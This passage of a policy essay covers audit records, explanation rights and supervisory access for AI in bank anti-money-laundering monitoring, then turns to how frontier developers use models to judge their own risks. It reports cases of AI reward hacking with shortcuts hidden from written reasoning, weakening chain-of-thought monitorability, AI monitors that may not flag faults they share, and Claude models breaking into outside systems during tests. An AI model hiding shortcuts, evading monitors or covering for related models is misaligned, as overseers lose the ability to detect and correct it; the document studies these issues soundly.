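With all eight items, the examiner can locate the failure fairly precisely. The scoring model raised an alert, but under the policy reviewers were not to check the recipient, which was the only suspicious thing about the payment. The head of compliance has the most to explain, followed by the data team's leader, who left other customers' payments to the agency out of the inputs. If the bank had lost the last item, the file would name only the reviewer, who could then become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone merely because of poor filing.

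An opinion article in American Banker suggests testing that item by checking whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without first making a phone call.

Under the State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026), human review requires a responsible person to confirm that the output is correct, appropriate and something they are "willing to stand behind". This is a good standard, but a reviewer could appear to meet it by clicking a button marked "confirm". Recording what the reviewer opened, and for how long, gives an examiner more evidence of whether they checked the output.

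An agent that works through several steps needs a longer record. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in such evidence, told the FSB that this record might include the sources the agent consulted, its tools and permissions, what it had in memory and the points at which it needed a person's approval.

The bank also needs records for payments that raised no alert, or nobody could reconstruct why the software passed the other 58 students. These records would need little storage. If the inputs, score and version numbers take up two kilobytes per payment, a million payments a month need two gigabytes, and the bank can store each policy and threshold once, with its dates. Privacy is a stronger objection than storage because nearly all of these records would describe innocent customers, so the bank would have to limit who can read them and how long it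 keeps them.

### Why a second run may give a different answer

If the bank has kept the February scoring model and the input data, the examiner can run the model again and should get 12%. Rerunning the language model may give a different answer, even if nothing about it has changed.

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it gives every possible next word a probability, and the software around it usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. If the model gives "close" a probability of 70% and "escalate" 30%, about three reruns in ten will contradict a recorded recommendation to close. A different word early in the answer can also change everything after it, because the model takes its own earlier words as input.

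Engineers can turn this randomness off by having the model always choose the most likely word, but small differences may remain. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001 from left to right, but to 0.6 if the machine adds the last two numbers first. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. When two words are almost equally likely, the resulting difference can change which one the model chooses.

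The provider may also have altered or withdrawn the model since March, and any page the model looked up may have changed. So the bank can't rely on regenerating the text that the reviewer saw and has to store it.

Running the model again can still show how consistent its recommendation was. If the March version is available and recommends closing the alert in 70 of 100 runs, the recommendation depended a good deal on chance, and the examiner could reasonably ask whether the bank knew this. A single rerun that recommended escalation would show very little.

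The OCC's November framework for examiners takes some account of this. According to Morrison Foerster, it suggests that banks may adapt their checks to systems that give varying answers or that vendors update continuously, and may treat prompts, outputs and logs as data to manage.

### How far to trust the stated reasons

The language model's stated reason for closing the alert was that the payment looked like student rent. Reed and colleagues warned that such an explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Many models now also write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. This seems to be better evidence, since the model can use the text to work out its answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025) recommended monitoring it for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that some misbehaviour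 would escape notice and that the method might be fragile.

A training accident at Google shows how a model's written reasoning can become unreliable as a record. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts, which are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. The model took 11.2% of its shortcuts without mentioning them at the start of training, and 36.4% by the end. Words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. An auditor who searched the reasoning for those words would have wrongly thought that cheating was declining.

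The run was small and was not part of a production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning cheating in the first run. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes these results and adds that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any current model. People didn't know this when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released because the test for it did not yet exist.

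Even at the end of Google's run, the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts. An examiner should therefore take written reasoning seriously when it reveals a fault, but should not treat clean reasoning as proof that no fault occurred. A bank that buys access to a model usually can't find out whether the model's training included a similar accident.

This evidence may also get weaker. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models can reason without writing anything down and control what they do write. Better underlying models and some design changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over written reasoning. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they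 grow more capable. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that its own testing of models before release pointed the same way. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that AI that people cannot monitor undermines accountability.

I think this is less serious for a bank than for an AI company watching an agent for sabotage, because an examiner can test a stated reason by experiment. Suppose the language model recommends closing the student's alert in 46 of 50 runs. The examiner then changes the customer from a student to a retired plumber, changes nothing else, and the model still recommends closing the alert in 45 of 50 runs. Being a student evidently made little difference, even if the model gave it as a reason. But the examiner can run this test only if the bank has kept the inputs and the prompt, and if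 the model is still available.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial changes, and must support monitoring by both the developer and the organisation that uses the system. For some remote biometric identification systems, the logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit scoring, so a lender could plausibly comply with logs that left out the policy text and the name of whoever approved the threshold.

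The Act requires developers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and banks to keep them with the records that financial law already requires. A bank that kept logs for only six months would have deleted the student's record a year before the examiner asked for it. Software that only monitors for laundering is not on the Act's high-risk list anyway. Anti-money-laundering law generally makes banks keep records for five years, but it mainly covers customers' documents and transactions, so a bank could comply and still lose its record of the old threshold.

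The person affected has a separate right to an explanation, which the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found the customer's finances inadequate. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The agency could not satisfy this by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

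SCHUFA had withheld details of its scoring as a trade secret. Under the 2025 ruling, a company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

The ruling doesn't list what companies must store, but the word "actually" seems to imply that they must keep a good deal. An agency that has replaced its model without keeping a copy can say only what the new model would have done with the customer's data. However, the right covers only automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, and the law generally forbids banks from telling customers that they have been reported for suspected money laundering, so in the student case the explanation would have to go to the regulator.

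### What American guidance asks of banks

American regulators start from the model instead of the individual decision. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued joint guidance that the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. It replaced their 2011 guidance on models and a 2021 statement on models for anti-money-laundering work.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", a critical review of a model by people with the expertise, independence and standing to have it changed. Reviewers under pressure from the model's users, as they were at JPMorgan, may lack that standing even if they have the expertise.

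Reviewers should examine a model's conceptual soundness, including its assumptions and the choice of data, and document what they find. At the invented bank, this should have revealed how few of the past cases involved students. Reviewers should also compare the model's outputs with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis. The same principles apply to a vendor's model, even though the bank may not receive its code or data. The bank should learn what it can about the model's design, development data and performance, keep checking the results, and document and justify any changes it makes for its own use.

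This is sensible advice about models, but a bank could follow it and still be unable to reconstruct the decision on a single payment. Its two sentences on documentation cover continuity and tracking recommendations and repairs.

The guidance also leaves out much monitoring software. It excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, which probably excludes Robodebt's averaging and TD Bank's monitoring scenarios. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management. If an American bank had an agent like CommBank's, the guidance would not cover the agent and might not cover the simple rules it drafted. These exclusions are hard to reconcile with the OCC's later view that a system's risk depends more on its consequences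 than on its technical sophistication.

The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance with the guidance "alone" will not bring supervisory criticism. A footnote in the guidance still allows action against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of models. According to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners had long treated the 2011 version as if it had the force of law. An examiner who finds an unvalidated model for detecting money laundering must now connect it to a legal breach or an unsafe practice. This may be easy after a scandal but will be harder before one, when criticism would do more good.

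In April the agencies also promised a request for information (a formal call for public comment) on how banks manage the risks of AI models, including generative and agentic ones. They said it would come "in the near future", but it does not seem to have appeared by early December. In June, Stanley (2026) wrote in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that regulators had signalled that the technology was moving too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. In late September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that federal banking agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance.

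### Checking payments that nobody flagged

Outcomes analysis is difficult for money laundering. At the hypothetical bank with a million transactions a month, an auditor could check all 5,000 alerts against perfect records and still learn nothing about the 400 illicit transactions among the 995,000 that the software did not flag.

To find out about those, the auditor has to sample them. With a random sample of 3,000, the chance of finding no illicit transactions at all is

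(1 − 400/995,000)^3,000 ≈ 0.30

So about three such audits in ten would find nothing. If an auditor finds no illicit transactions in a sample of n, their true share could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Here that is 0.1%, or about 995 illicit transactions, more than the 600 the system caught. The auditor could rule out a catch rate below about 38%, but not much else, so the audit would not support a claim that the software misses nothing, which the bank might be tempted to make.

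At 20 minutes each, the 3,000 checks would take 1,000 hours. For a 95% chance of finding at least one illicit transaction, the auditor would need to check about 7,450, which would take nearly 2,500 hours, 50% more than the bank takes to review its alerts. The calculation also assumes that a reviewer recognises every illicit transaction they see.

Auditors can learn more from the same effort by sampling more heavily just below the threshold. The bank's lower threshold would have raised 15,000 more alerts and caught 200 more illicit transactions, so half of the 400 misses lie between the two thresholds. If auditors take 2,000 of the 3,000 cases from this band, they should find about 27 illicit ones. Each sampled case represents 7.5 in the band, so they would estimate about 200 misses there, with a plausible range of roughly 130 to 290. That is precise enough for a risk committee to discuss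 whether the threshold is too high.

The auditor has to record how many cases came from each group. An auditor who forgot, and treated the 3,000 cases as a simple random sample, would estimate almost 9,000 misses from the 27 illicit cases among them.

This approach leaves only 1,000 cases to cover the other 980,000 transactions. The auditor has about an 82% chance of finding none of the 200 illicit transactions there, and finding none would be consistent with as many as 2,900. The model was most confidently wrong about these illicit transactions, and a learned definition with a blind spot will tend to put them there. An auditor who sampled only near the threshold would miss them and measure only errors that the bank already partly suspects.

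Even a large random sample of payments might not have exposed the student scheme, because each payment looked like rent. The auditor would have done better to sample recipients and look at everyone who paid them. A few minutes spent reviewing the letting agency's incoming payments would have shown all 60 students together.

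## What regulators must be able to see and test

The bank can let an auditor it hires look through the letting agency's incoming payments, but a regulator needs a legal power to see them and has to know what to ask for. The table lists the kinds of access from least to most and shows what each could have contributed in the invented case of the 60 students.

| What the regulator gets | What it can reveal | What can stay hidden |
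|---|---|---|
| A summary written by the bank | The bank has never tested its software for missed cases | Whatever the bank left out or didn't know |
| Documentation of the system | Few of the training cases involved students | Whether staff used the software as the documents describe |
| Decision records | The reviewer closed an alert in four minutes without looking up the agency | The pattern across 60 accounts, if the regulator asks for only a few files |
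| Interviews with staff | Who chose the threshold, and whether anyone objected | Faults that nobody at the bank noticed |
| Permission to submit test cases | The software passes an invented network of students | Schemes that the testers didn't think of |
| Full access to the model and data | The other 58 accounts, and how many alerts a lower threshold would have raised | Why people made the choices they did |

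Summaries take little effort to review, and a regulator that supervises thousands of firms has to rely on them for most. It can use them to identify firms that admit to having no controls. They are much less useful for detecting a firm that has the wrong kind of controls, as TD Bank's accurate but misleading statement about Zelle showed.

Regulators still need to interview people, even with more technical access. With a copy of JPMorgan's risk model, a regulator would have found the faulty formula, but not that the portfolio's managers were pressuring the staff who had to validate the model. Regulators learn more by questioning people separately, since an analyst and an executive may give different accounts of who knew about a fault.

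Test cases let a regulator check software without understanding how it works. In 2025 De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, used them to check sanctions screening systems, which compare customers and payments with lists of people and organisations that firms may not deal with. It ran test data through the systems of 59 institutions, including 21 banks, and 15 of the 59 are now making repairs, according to DNB's *Integrity Supervision in Focus 2026* (2026). DNB also found that the systems of banks and payment firms had clearly improved since a smaller round of tests in 2022.

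A regulator can easily write test cases for sanctions screening because the sanctions list shows which names the system should flag. To test a money laundering monitor, the regulator would have to invent a scheme and mix it with ordinary payments in a copy of the bank's system. A firm may also prepare for the test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution during them, and researchers found the difference by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. A regulator should therefore use test data the firm hasn't seen, and compare the results with records of how the system treats real customers.

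With full access, a regulator can rerun the system on past months' data under different settings and search the cases that nobody flagged. The data may matter more than the code, since Obermeyer's team found the bias in the hospital software by comparing its scores with patients' health records. But full access requires specialists that many regulators lack, and it exposes the payments of many innocent customers.

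### What the law allows

Bank supervisors can already demand a lot of information from banks. British regulators, for example, can require documents, question staff and make a bank pay for an outside expert's report. Even when supervisors can see a problem, the bank may not fix it. TD went on neglecting its monitoring despite the OCC's repeated criticism.

Under Article 74 of the EU AI Act (2024 text), the authorities that enforce the Act can require the developer of a high-risk system to give them full access to its documentation and to the data used to train and test it, remotely if necessary. For systems that banks use to provide financial services, the authority is normally the bank's own financial supervisor. An authority can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance, and only after tests and audits based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. Under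 Article 77, a body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality regulator, can ask for a technical test of the system if the documents aren't enough to determine whether it discriminates.

These powers are strong but have two gaps. Article 74 mentions source code but not the numbers a model has learned, which store any learned risk definition. An authority that wanted them would have to rely on its general powers to inspect products, or test the system from outside. The powers also depend on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A supervisor could therefore obtain the training data behind a vendor's credit score, but Article 74 gives it no right to the training data behind the same vendor's money laundering monitor.

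In May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the international body for securities regulators, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. It covers every stage of a system's life and every type of AI, from older machine learning to agents, but its tools are neither binding nor prescriptive, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). Investment Executive's *IOSCO takes on growing AI risk* reports that the toolkit sets out approaches to governance, risk management, disclosure, record keeping and reporting, along with metrics for tracking how firms use AI. Regulators can use it to decide what to ask an exchange or a fund manager, but it gives them no new powers, so national law determines whether the firm has to answer.

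### Answers that only the supplier has

Suppose the regulator asks the invented bank whether the language model that recommended closing the student's alert was trained on any real laundering cases. The bank has to answer, but only the model's developer knows what the training data included.

The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other financial firms, responded to the FSB's draft guidance in July 2026. GFMA (2026) says that most of the large language models financial institutions use come from a few suppliers, which don't give them access to training data, testing methods or validation data. Banks may lack the bargaining power to get better terms. AI can also be part of a product that a bank bought for another purpose. Each major supplier tends to have its own logging and safety controls, so a bank that uses several has to build a separate monitoring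 arrangement for each.

GFMA wants suppliers to provide standard documents about their models and data, and to tell customers promptly about important changes. It also wants regulators to recognise "shared responsibility" between banks, vendors and the vendors' own suppliers. That would be useful if each company had to answer for the part it controls. If it only reduced what the regulator could expect of the bank, the regulator would have some questions that no company had to answer.

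A bank can work around part of the problem by running its own tests on the model, as the examiner did by replacing the student with a retired plumber. These tests can show that a model treats students leniently, but not what data it was trained on or whether the supplier already knew about the fault.

European law gives regulators some direct powers over suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires contracts for critical or important functions to give banks and their supervisors rights of access and audit. It also lets the EU's financial authorities designate a technology supplier as critical and oversee it themselves. They can demand documents, question staff and inspect premises, and a supplier that refuses can face daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. They issue their conclusions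 as recommendations. If the supplier ignores these, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the service. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no specialist developer of AI models such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

Britain's equivalent regime began as a response to banks' dependence on cloud computing. HM Treasury (2024) traces it to a 2021 warning by the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee that reliance on a few suppliers could threaten financial stability. The Treasury Committee's January 2026 report on AI urged the government to use the regime for AI and cloud providers (Financial Institutions News, 2026). On 13 July the government designated its first four critical third parties, companies belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

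Britain has designated four cloud providers as critical third parties. Two of them also develop leading AI models, but no company that only develops AI has been designated. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* explains that regulators can now gather information from the four, assess their resilience, and make and enforce rules for them. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud provider designations ‘bring UK critical third parties regime to life’* adds that they must follow six fundamental rules, much like the high-level principles that bind financial firms. The oversight covers only their systemic services to the financial sector, and banks remain responsible for the risks their suppliers bring.

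Both regimes mainly aim to keep services running. A regulator can use them to find out how quickly Microsoft would restore a bank's systems after a failure, but they are poorly suited to finding out why a model running on Microsoft's servers rates students as low risk. GFMA nevertheless suggests that the British framework may help with sharing information about AI, and the government can still designate an AI developer later if its failure could threaten financial stability.

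### How a bank beat its supervisor in court

Access is of little use to a regulator that misunderstands what compliance looks like. The Dutch online bank bunq showed that a regulator can make this mistake.

Dutch law required banks to establish the purpose and intended nature of each customer relationship, and then to monitor the customer's payments. bunq gave most new retail customers a "regular user profile" that it had built with data analysis and AI, instead of asking every customer what the account was for. Allen & Overy's *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence* lists some of the profile's limits, including an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. The bank kept checking whether customers still fitted the profile and questioned those who didn't.

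DNB examined bunq in November 2018 and in July 2019 ordered it to change its methods. DNB thought bunq had only assumed the purpose of each account and was finding out the real one later, from the payments. Bird & Bird's *New technologies in customer due diligence and transaction monitoring* describes a further objection, that if all retail customers have the same profile, the bank cannot tell what is unusual for any one of them. According to the Dutch technology publication Computable, DNB wanted the bank to ask each new customer explicitly what the account was for.

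The Dutch bank bunq took its supervisor, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), to court. On 18 October 2022 the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, ruled for bunq on the main point. It found that the law specified what a customer check had to achieve but not how to carry it out. A bank could rely on an assumption if it had good reasons for it and could use it to assess the customer's risk. DNB's objection to bunq's monitoring relied on its objection to the customer profile, so it failed too. The tribunal held that DNB had not proved these breaches.

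The tribunal did uphold some of the breaches alleged by the supervisor, DNB, which stressed them in its *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022), published the same day. The bank had not properly investigated where some customers' money came from or who ultimately owned some business customers. It had also broken the rules on politically exposed persons, such as ministers, whose positions put them at greater risk of bribery.

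The tribunal ruled that Bunq can use AI to check for money laundering (*Bunq can use AI to check for money laundering, court rules*, DutchNews.nl, 2022). It found that DNB couldn't condemn a method for being different from the one it expected, but it did not find that the bank's software was good at detecting laundering. DNB had in effect enforced a rule that was not in the law, as Colorado's programmers did when they wrote their own limits into the benefits system.

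### What DNB did next

The ruling made DNB reduce fines it had imposed on bunq in 2020. In August 2023 a Rotterdam court cut them by a further 85%, from nearly €900,000 to about €128,250, according to *Banking Regulation 2025* (de Graaf and de Jong, 2025). In October 2023 DNB proposed a more risk-based approach to money laundering, with fewer needless checks. De Graaf and de Jong say only that this could be connected to the case. DNB was probably changing anyway, since the law firm VBK's *Trendbreuk in toezicht DNB bij bestrijding financieel-economische criminaliteit* (2022) had described a "trend break" in DNB's supervision a month before the ruling.

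The ruling's clearest effect was on how DNB built its next case against bunq. In May 2025 it fined the bank €2.6 million for poor monitoring of high-risk customers between January 2021 and May 2022. DNB's *Beslissing op bezwaar* (2025), which rejected bunq's objection, says that partly because of the ruling, DNB did not comment on the design of the bank's monitoring, including its mix of written rules and machine learning. DNB looked instead at whether a customer's file as a whole showed that the bank had done what the law required.

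DNB decided that the answer was no in 24 of the 36 files it examined, and it based the fine on four of them. In one, the software had never raised an alert about a young customer whose payments DNB found striking. In other files, staff had closed alerts without giving a reason.

The bank argued that no monitoring system catches every case, and that it could miss fewer only by flagging more harmless ones. DNB accepted the first point but replied that a reviewer who considers the customer's whole history can notice payments the software missed. The bank also said that its analysts had reviewed alerts in batches, so some had no recorded reason, and that a missing record doesn't prove nobody did the work. It produced lists of the batches in June 2025, three years after DNB had asked for complete files. DNB could not match the numbers in one list to the alerts the bank had disclosed earlier, and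 held that a bank bears the risk of its own poor records. The bank appealed in November 2025, according to DNB's *Fine for bunq B.V. for insufficient customer due diligence* (2025).

Whatever the court decides, the freedom bunq won in 2022 to choose its own methods made its records more important. A supervisor that has to judge results, rather than check whether a bank followed a prescribed method, must be able to reconstruct what the bank did. DNB says that proving a breach of an open standard like this one takes even more evidence than proving a breach of a detailed rule.

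That freedom may also shrink. New EU rules will replace the Dutch law in July 2027, and the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is writing binding standards for checking customers and reporting suspicious transactions.

### What the industry objects to

GFMA broadly supported the FSB's draft, but it worried that supervisors would turn optional good practices into requirements. It wanted the FSB to present AI inventories, documentation methods and case studies only as examples, and warned that rigid rules for particular technologies "would quickly become obsolete". The bunq case supports this objection to some extent. But a firm that wants to choose its own methods has to let the regulator see how well they work, because with both flexible rules and limited access, the regulator would have little to rely on beyond the firm's own claims.

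GFMA also wants firms to decide for themselves how material each use of AI is, and so how much documentation and testing it needs. That is sensible for a tool that searches internal documents but riskier for monitoring software, given that TD left its domestic transfers unmonitored for years. A regulator could accept a firm's classification but ask for the full list of systems and test a few of those rated least material.

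GFMA says that conflicting definitions and duplicated requirements in different countries burden global banks. Regulators could reduce this burden by agreeing on one format for records, which would fit with GFMA's call for standard documents from suppliers. Bunq complained that DNB had spent months on four files, while bunq's analysts had to get through thousands. DNB denied this and attributed part of the delay to difficulty obtaining and using the bank's information. Orderly records would have saved both sides time.

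GFMA worries that detailed expectations might draw staff away from basic security protections. A supplier could object more directly that a copy of a fraud model would help thieves avoid detection, and that every regulator holding a copy is another target for hackers. This is a good argument against handing over copies but a weaker one against access, because a regulator can run its tests on the firm's premises or over a controlled connection and take away only the results.

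GFMA does not argue that trade secrets should limit what regulators see. Suppliers often withhold the same information from its members, so banks and regulators want much the same thing here. Suppliers are more likely to claim secrecy, as SCHUFA did. But a company can disclose a method to a regulator and still keep it from competitors, because the regulator already handles confidential information about banks and has a legal duty to protect it. The AI Act applies such a duty to information that authorities obtain under Article 74.

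### When supervisors use AI themselves

DNB used software to help choose which of bunq's personal customers to examine. According to bunq, DNB used an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and counts how many splits it takes to separate each customer from the rest. Unusual customers take fewer splits. DNB says the criteria included countries, payment volume, the customer's age relative to that volume, and high numbers of alerts and of reports to the authorities.

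The bank objected that such a method can be biased, lacks context and is a black box. DNB answered that its supervisors weigh the model's results but choose the files themselves, and that it uses the model at other institutions too. The two sides had more or less swapped positions since 2019, and DNB was now relying on a human in the loop. Its defence is fairly strong, because selection only meant that someone would read the file, and the fine was based on what people found in it. But the 24 failures in 36 files are weak evidence about bunq's customers in general, since DNB was looking for unusual ones.

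Other supervisors are also turning to AI. IOSCO surveyed 49 authorities about the technology they use for supervision, and AI was the enabler they named most often, according to XBRL International's *IOSCO maps the rise of SupTech, and AI’s appetite for good data* (2026). Their main motives were efficiency and speed. These answers show enthusiasm but do not show how well the tools work.

A supervisor's software may overlook the same cases as the bank's. Suppose each misses 400 of 1,000 illicit transactions. If their errors are unrelated, the supervisor's software will also miss 40% of the 400 that the bank's software missed, leaving 160 undetected. If both learned from similar past cases, the supervisor's software might miss 90% of those 400, leaving 360 undetected. The supervisor's software misses 40% of all the illicit transactions in both scenarios, so testing it alone would not reveal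 the difference.

Two of DNB's criteria, the numbers of alerts and reports, come from the bank's own monitoring, so a customer the bank's software missed will look more ordinary on those two measures. The other criteria can make up for this, and DNB's selection did include the young customer for whom bunq had no alerts. Both systems would probably have missed the 60 students, because a student paying £2,000 in rent isn't much of an outlier. Nobody seems to have published how often a bank's software and its supervisor's miss the same cases.

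AMLA is introducing a common method for scoring how risky each institution is, and DNB expects it to eventually replace DNB's own method. DNB doesn't say that the common method uses AI, but a blind spot in it could misdirect supervisors across the EU, whereas a fault in one supervisor's tool can be limited to one country.

A supervisor could look for its own blind spots by examining some files chosen at random. Ten files from one bank would show little, but a supervisor can combine samples from many banks. DNB carried out thematic examinations at 41 banks in 2025. Ten random files from each would have given it 410, enough to estimate the average failure rate at those banks to within about five percentage points. DNB could also have counted how many of the failures its model would have passed over.

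## How AI companies use AI to judge their own risks

De Nederlandsche Bank could pull random files from 41 banks because the law gives it access. No authority seems to do anything comparable at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. An inspector would also have less to compare a developer's judgements with. Parliaments define the money laundering that banks have to find, whereas a frontier developer largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, builds the tests and the monitoring system, and judges the result. It also makes money if it concludes that the model is safe to release. Caputo would let an AI system propose a risk threshold if an accountable person could reject it, but in this case that person works for the developer.

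AI companies often use their own models to judge risks, so a model may be judging a copy of itself or a closely related model. If both have the same fault, the judging model may not report it, as happened in the Anthropic simulations that DeBardeleben cites.

AI developers can examine the models they use more easily than banks can, because they have the training data, the model and the logs, whereas a bank often can't find out how its vendor trained a model. Knowledge and control, which critics say delegation separates, are therefore at least inside the same company.

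### What the law asks of developers

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk and test models against them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* closely follows the law's measure of catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The law doesn't specify which test results show that a model could cause that much harm, and OpenAI sorts models into its own tiers. For example, a model reaches the second biological tier if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI makes the final "holistic judgment" about whether a model has reached a tier, though the company says it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were.

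Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including when a company fails to follow its own framework.

That rule gives a company a reason to promise little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, repeats the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its voluntary safety policy and has no binding provisions on internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

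New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, will create an office to oversee developers inside the state's financial regulator.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act doesn't require routine inspection visits.

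Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice, under which they assign responsibility for risks to particular executives. OpenAI's framework names no individual. It makes one company responsible for complying with California's law and another, OpenAI Ireland, responsible for the EU code under its board's oversight. Unlike Britain's Senior Managers Regime, neither law requires a regulator to approve a named person.

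### Where models do the judging

A safety test can produce thousands of answers, and developers commonly use a model to decide which are dangerous or deceptive. That model's judgements then become part of how the developer defines danger in practice. If the developer switches to a newer version of the grading model, its products may seem to become safer or more dangerous even though they have not changed. Similarly, two versions of Claude disagreed about which conference papers were good enough.

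Developers also use models to look for misconduct by other models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes automated monitoring of its models during training, testing and staff use. It also includes Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of misalignment risk, the risk that models act on aims or reasoning their developer would reject. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that a company that knows how it will measure misalignment may end up training its models to do well on the measure, and he notes that Claude's review raised the same concern. A model can therefore criticise its developer's reasoning, but Anthropic trained the reviewer and chose how to respond.

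Models now also estimate quantities that bear on risk, such as how much of the work of building AI is done by AI itself. This matters because a company whose models improve their successors could lose control of the pace of development. In a September 2026 post on measuring that pace, Anthropic used its own models' ratings to estimate that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February.

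The estimate depends on what the rater counts as leading. Suppose Claude really led 15% of tasks, and the rater recognised all of those but also wrongly credited Claude with 13% of the rest. The result would be

0.15 + 0.85 × 0.13 ≈ 0.26

The February figure reduces this doubt, because a rater that wrongly credited Claude that often would have reported far more than 1% in February too. The rise is therefore more believable than the exact level, provided Anthropic used the same rater and definition for both months. People could check the level by rating a few hundred tasks themselves without seeing the model's answers.

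### Volume and speed

The companies' best argument for AI monitors is that there is too much material for people to read. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of model activity for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), an initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. At one minute each, people would have needed about 153,000 hours to review the flagged transcripts, or a year's work for 88 people. Reading all 481 million at that rate would have taken more than 4,500 people a year.

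OpenAI says that a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but that speed does little good if someone has to read the previous day's transcripts before giving the order.

Anthropic's search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. The known incidents served as a small test of the search. Finding all four is encouraging, but the true catch rate could still be only about 50%. The test was also easy if the engineers had those four incidents in mind when they designed the search.

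Checking more transcripts doesn't help if nobody tells the monitor what to look for. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to it. The company found the first three incidents only in July, when it went back through about 141,000 transcripts. Mowshowitz points out that this review followed events at OpenAI. The search, also done by an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident, from January, in the missed transcripts.

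People still had to decide what the incidents meant. In its assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, the company called the incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". The same transcripts can support a milder or a harsher finding, and Anthropic, which had the most to lose from the harsher one, wrote both.

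### What an outside evaluator found at Anthropic

The evaluator was METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' claims about risk. Earlier in the year, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from the company's models automating research.

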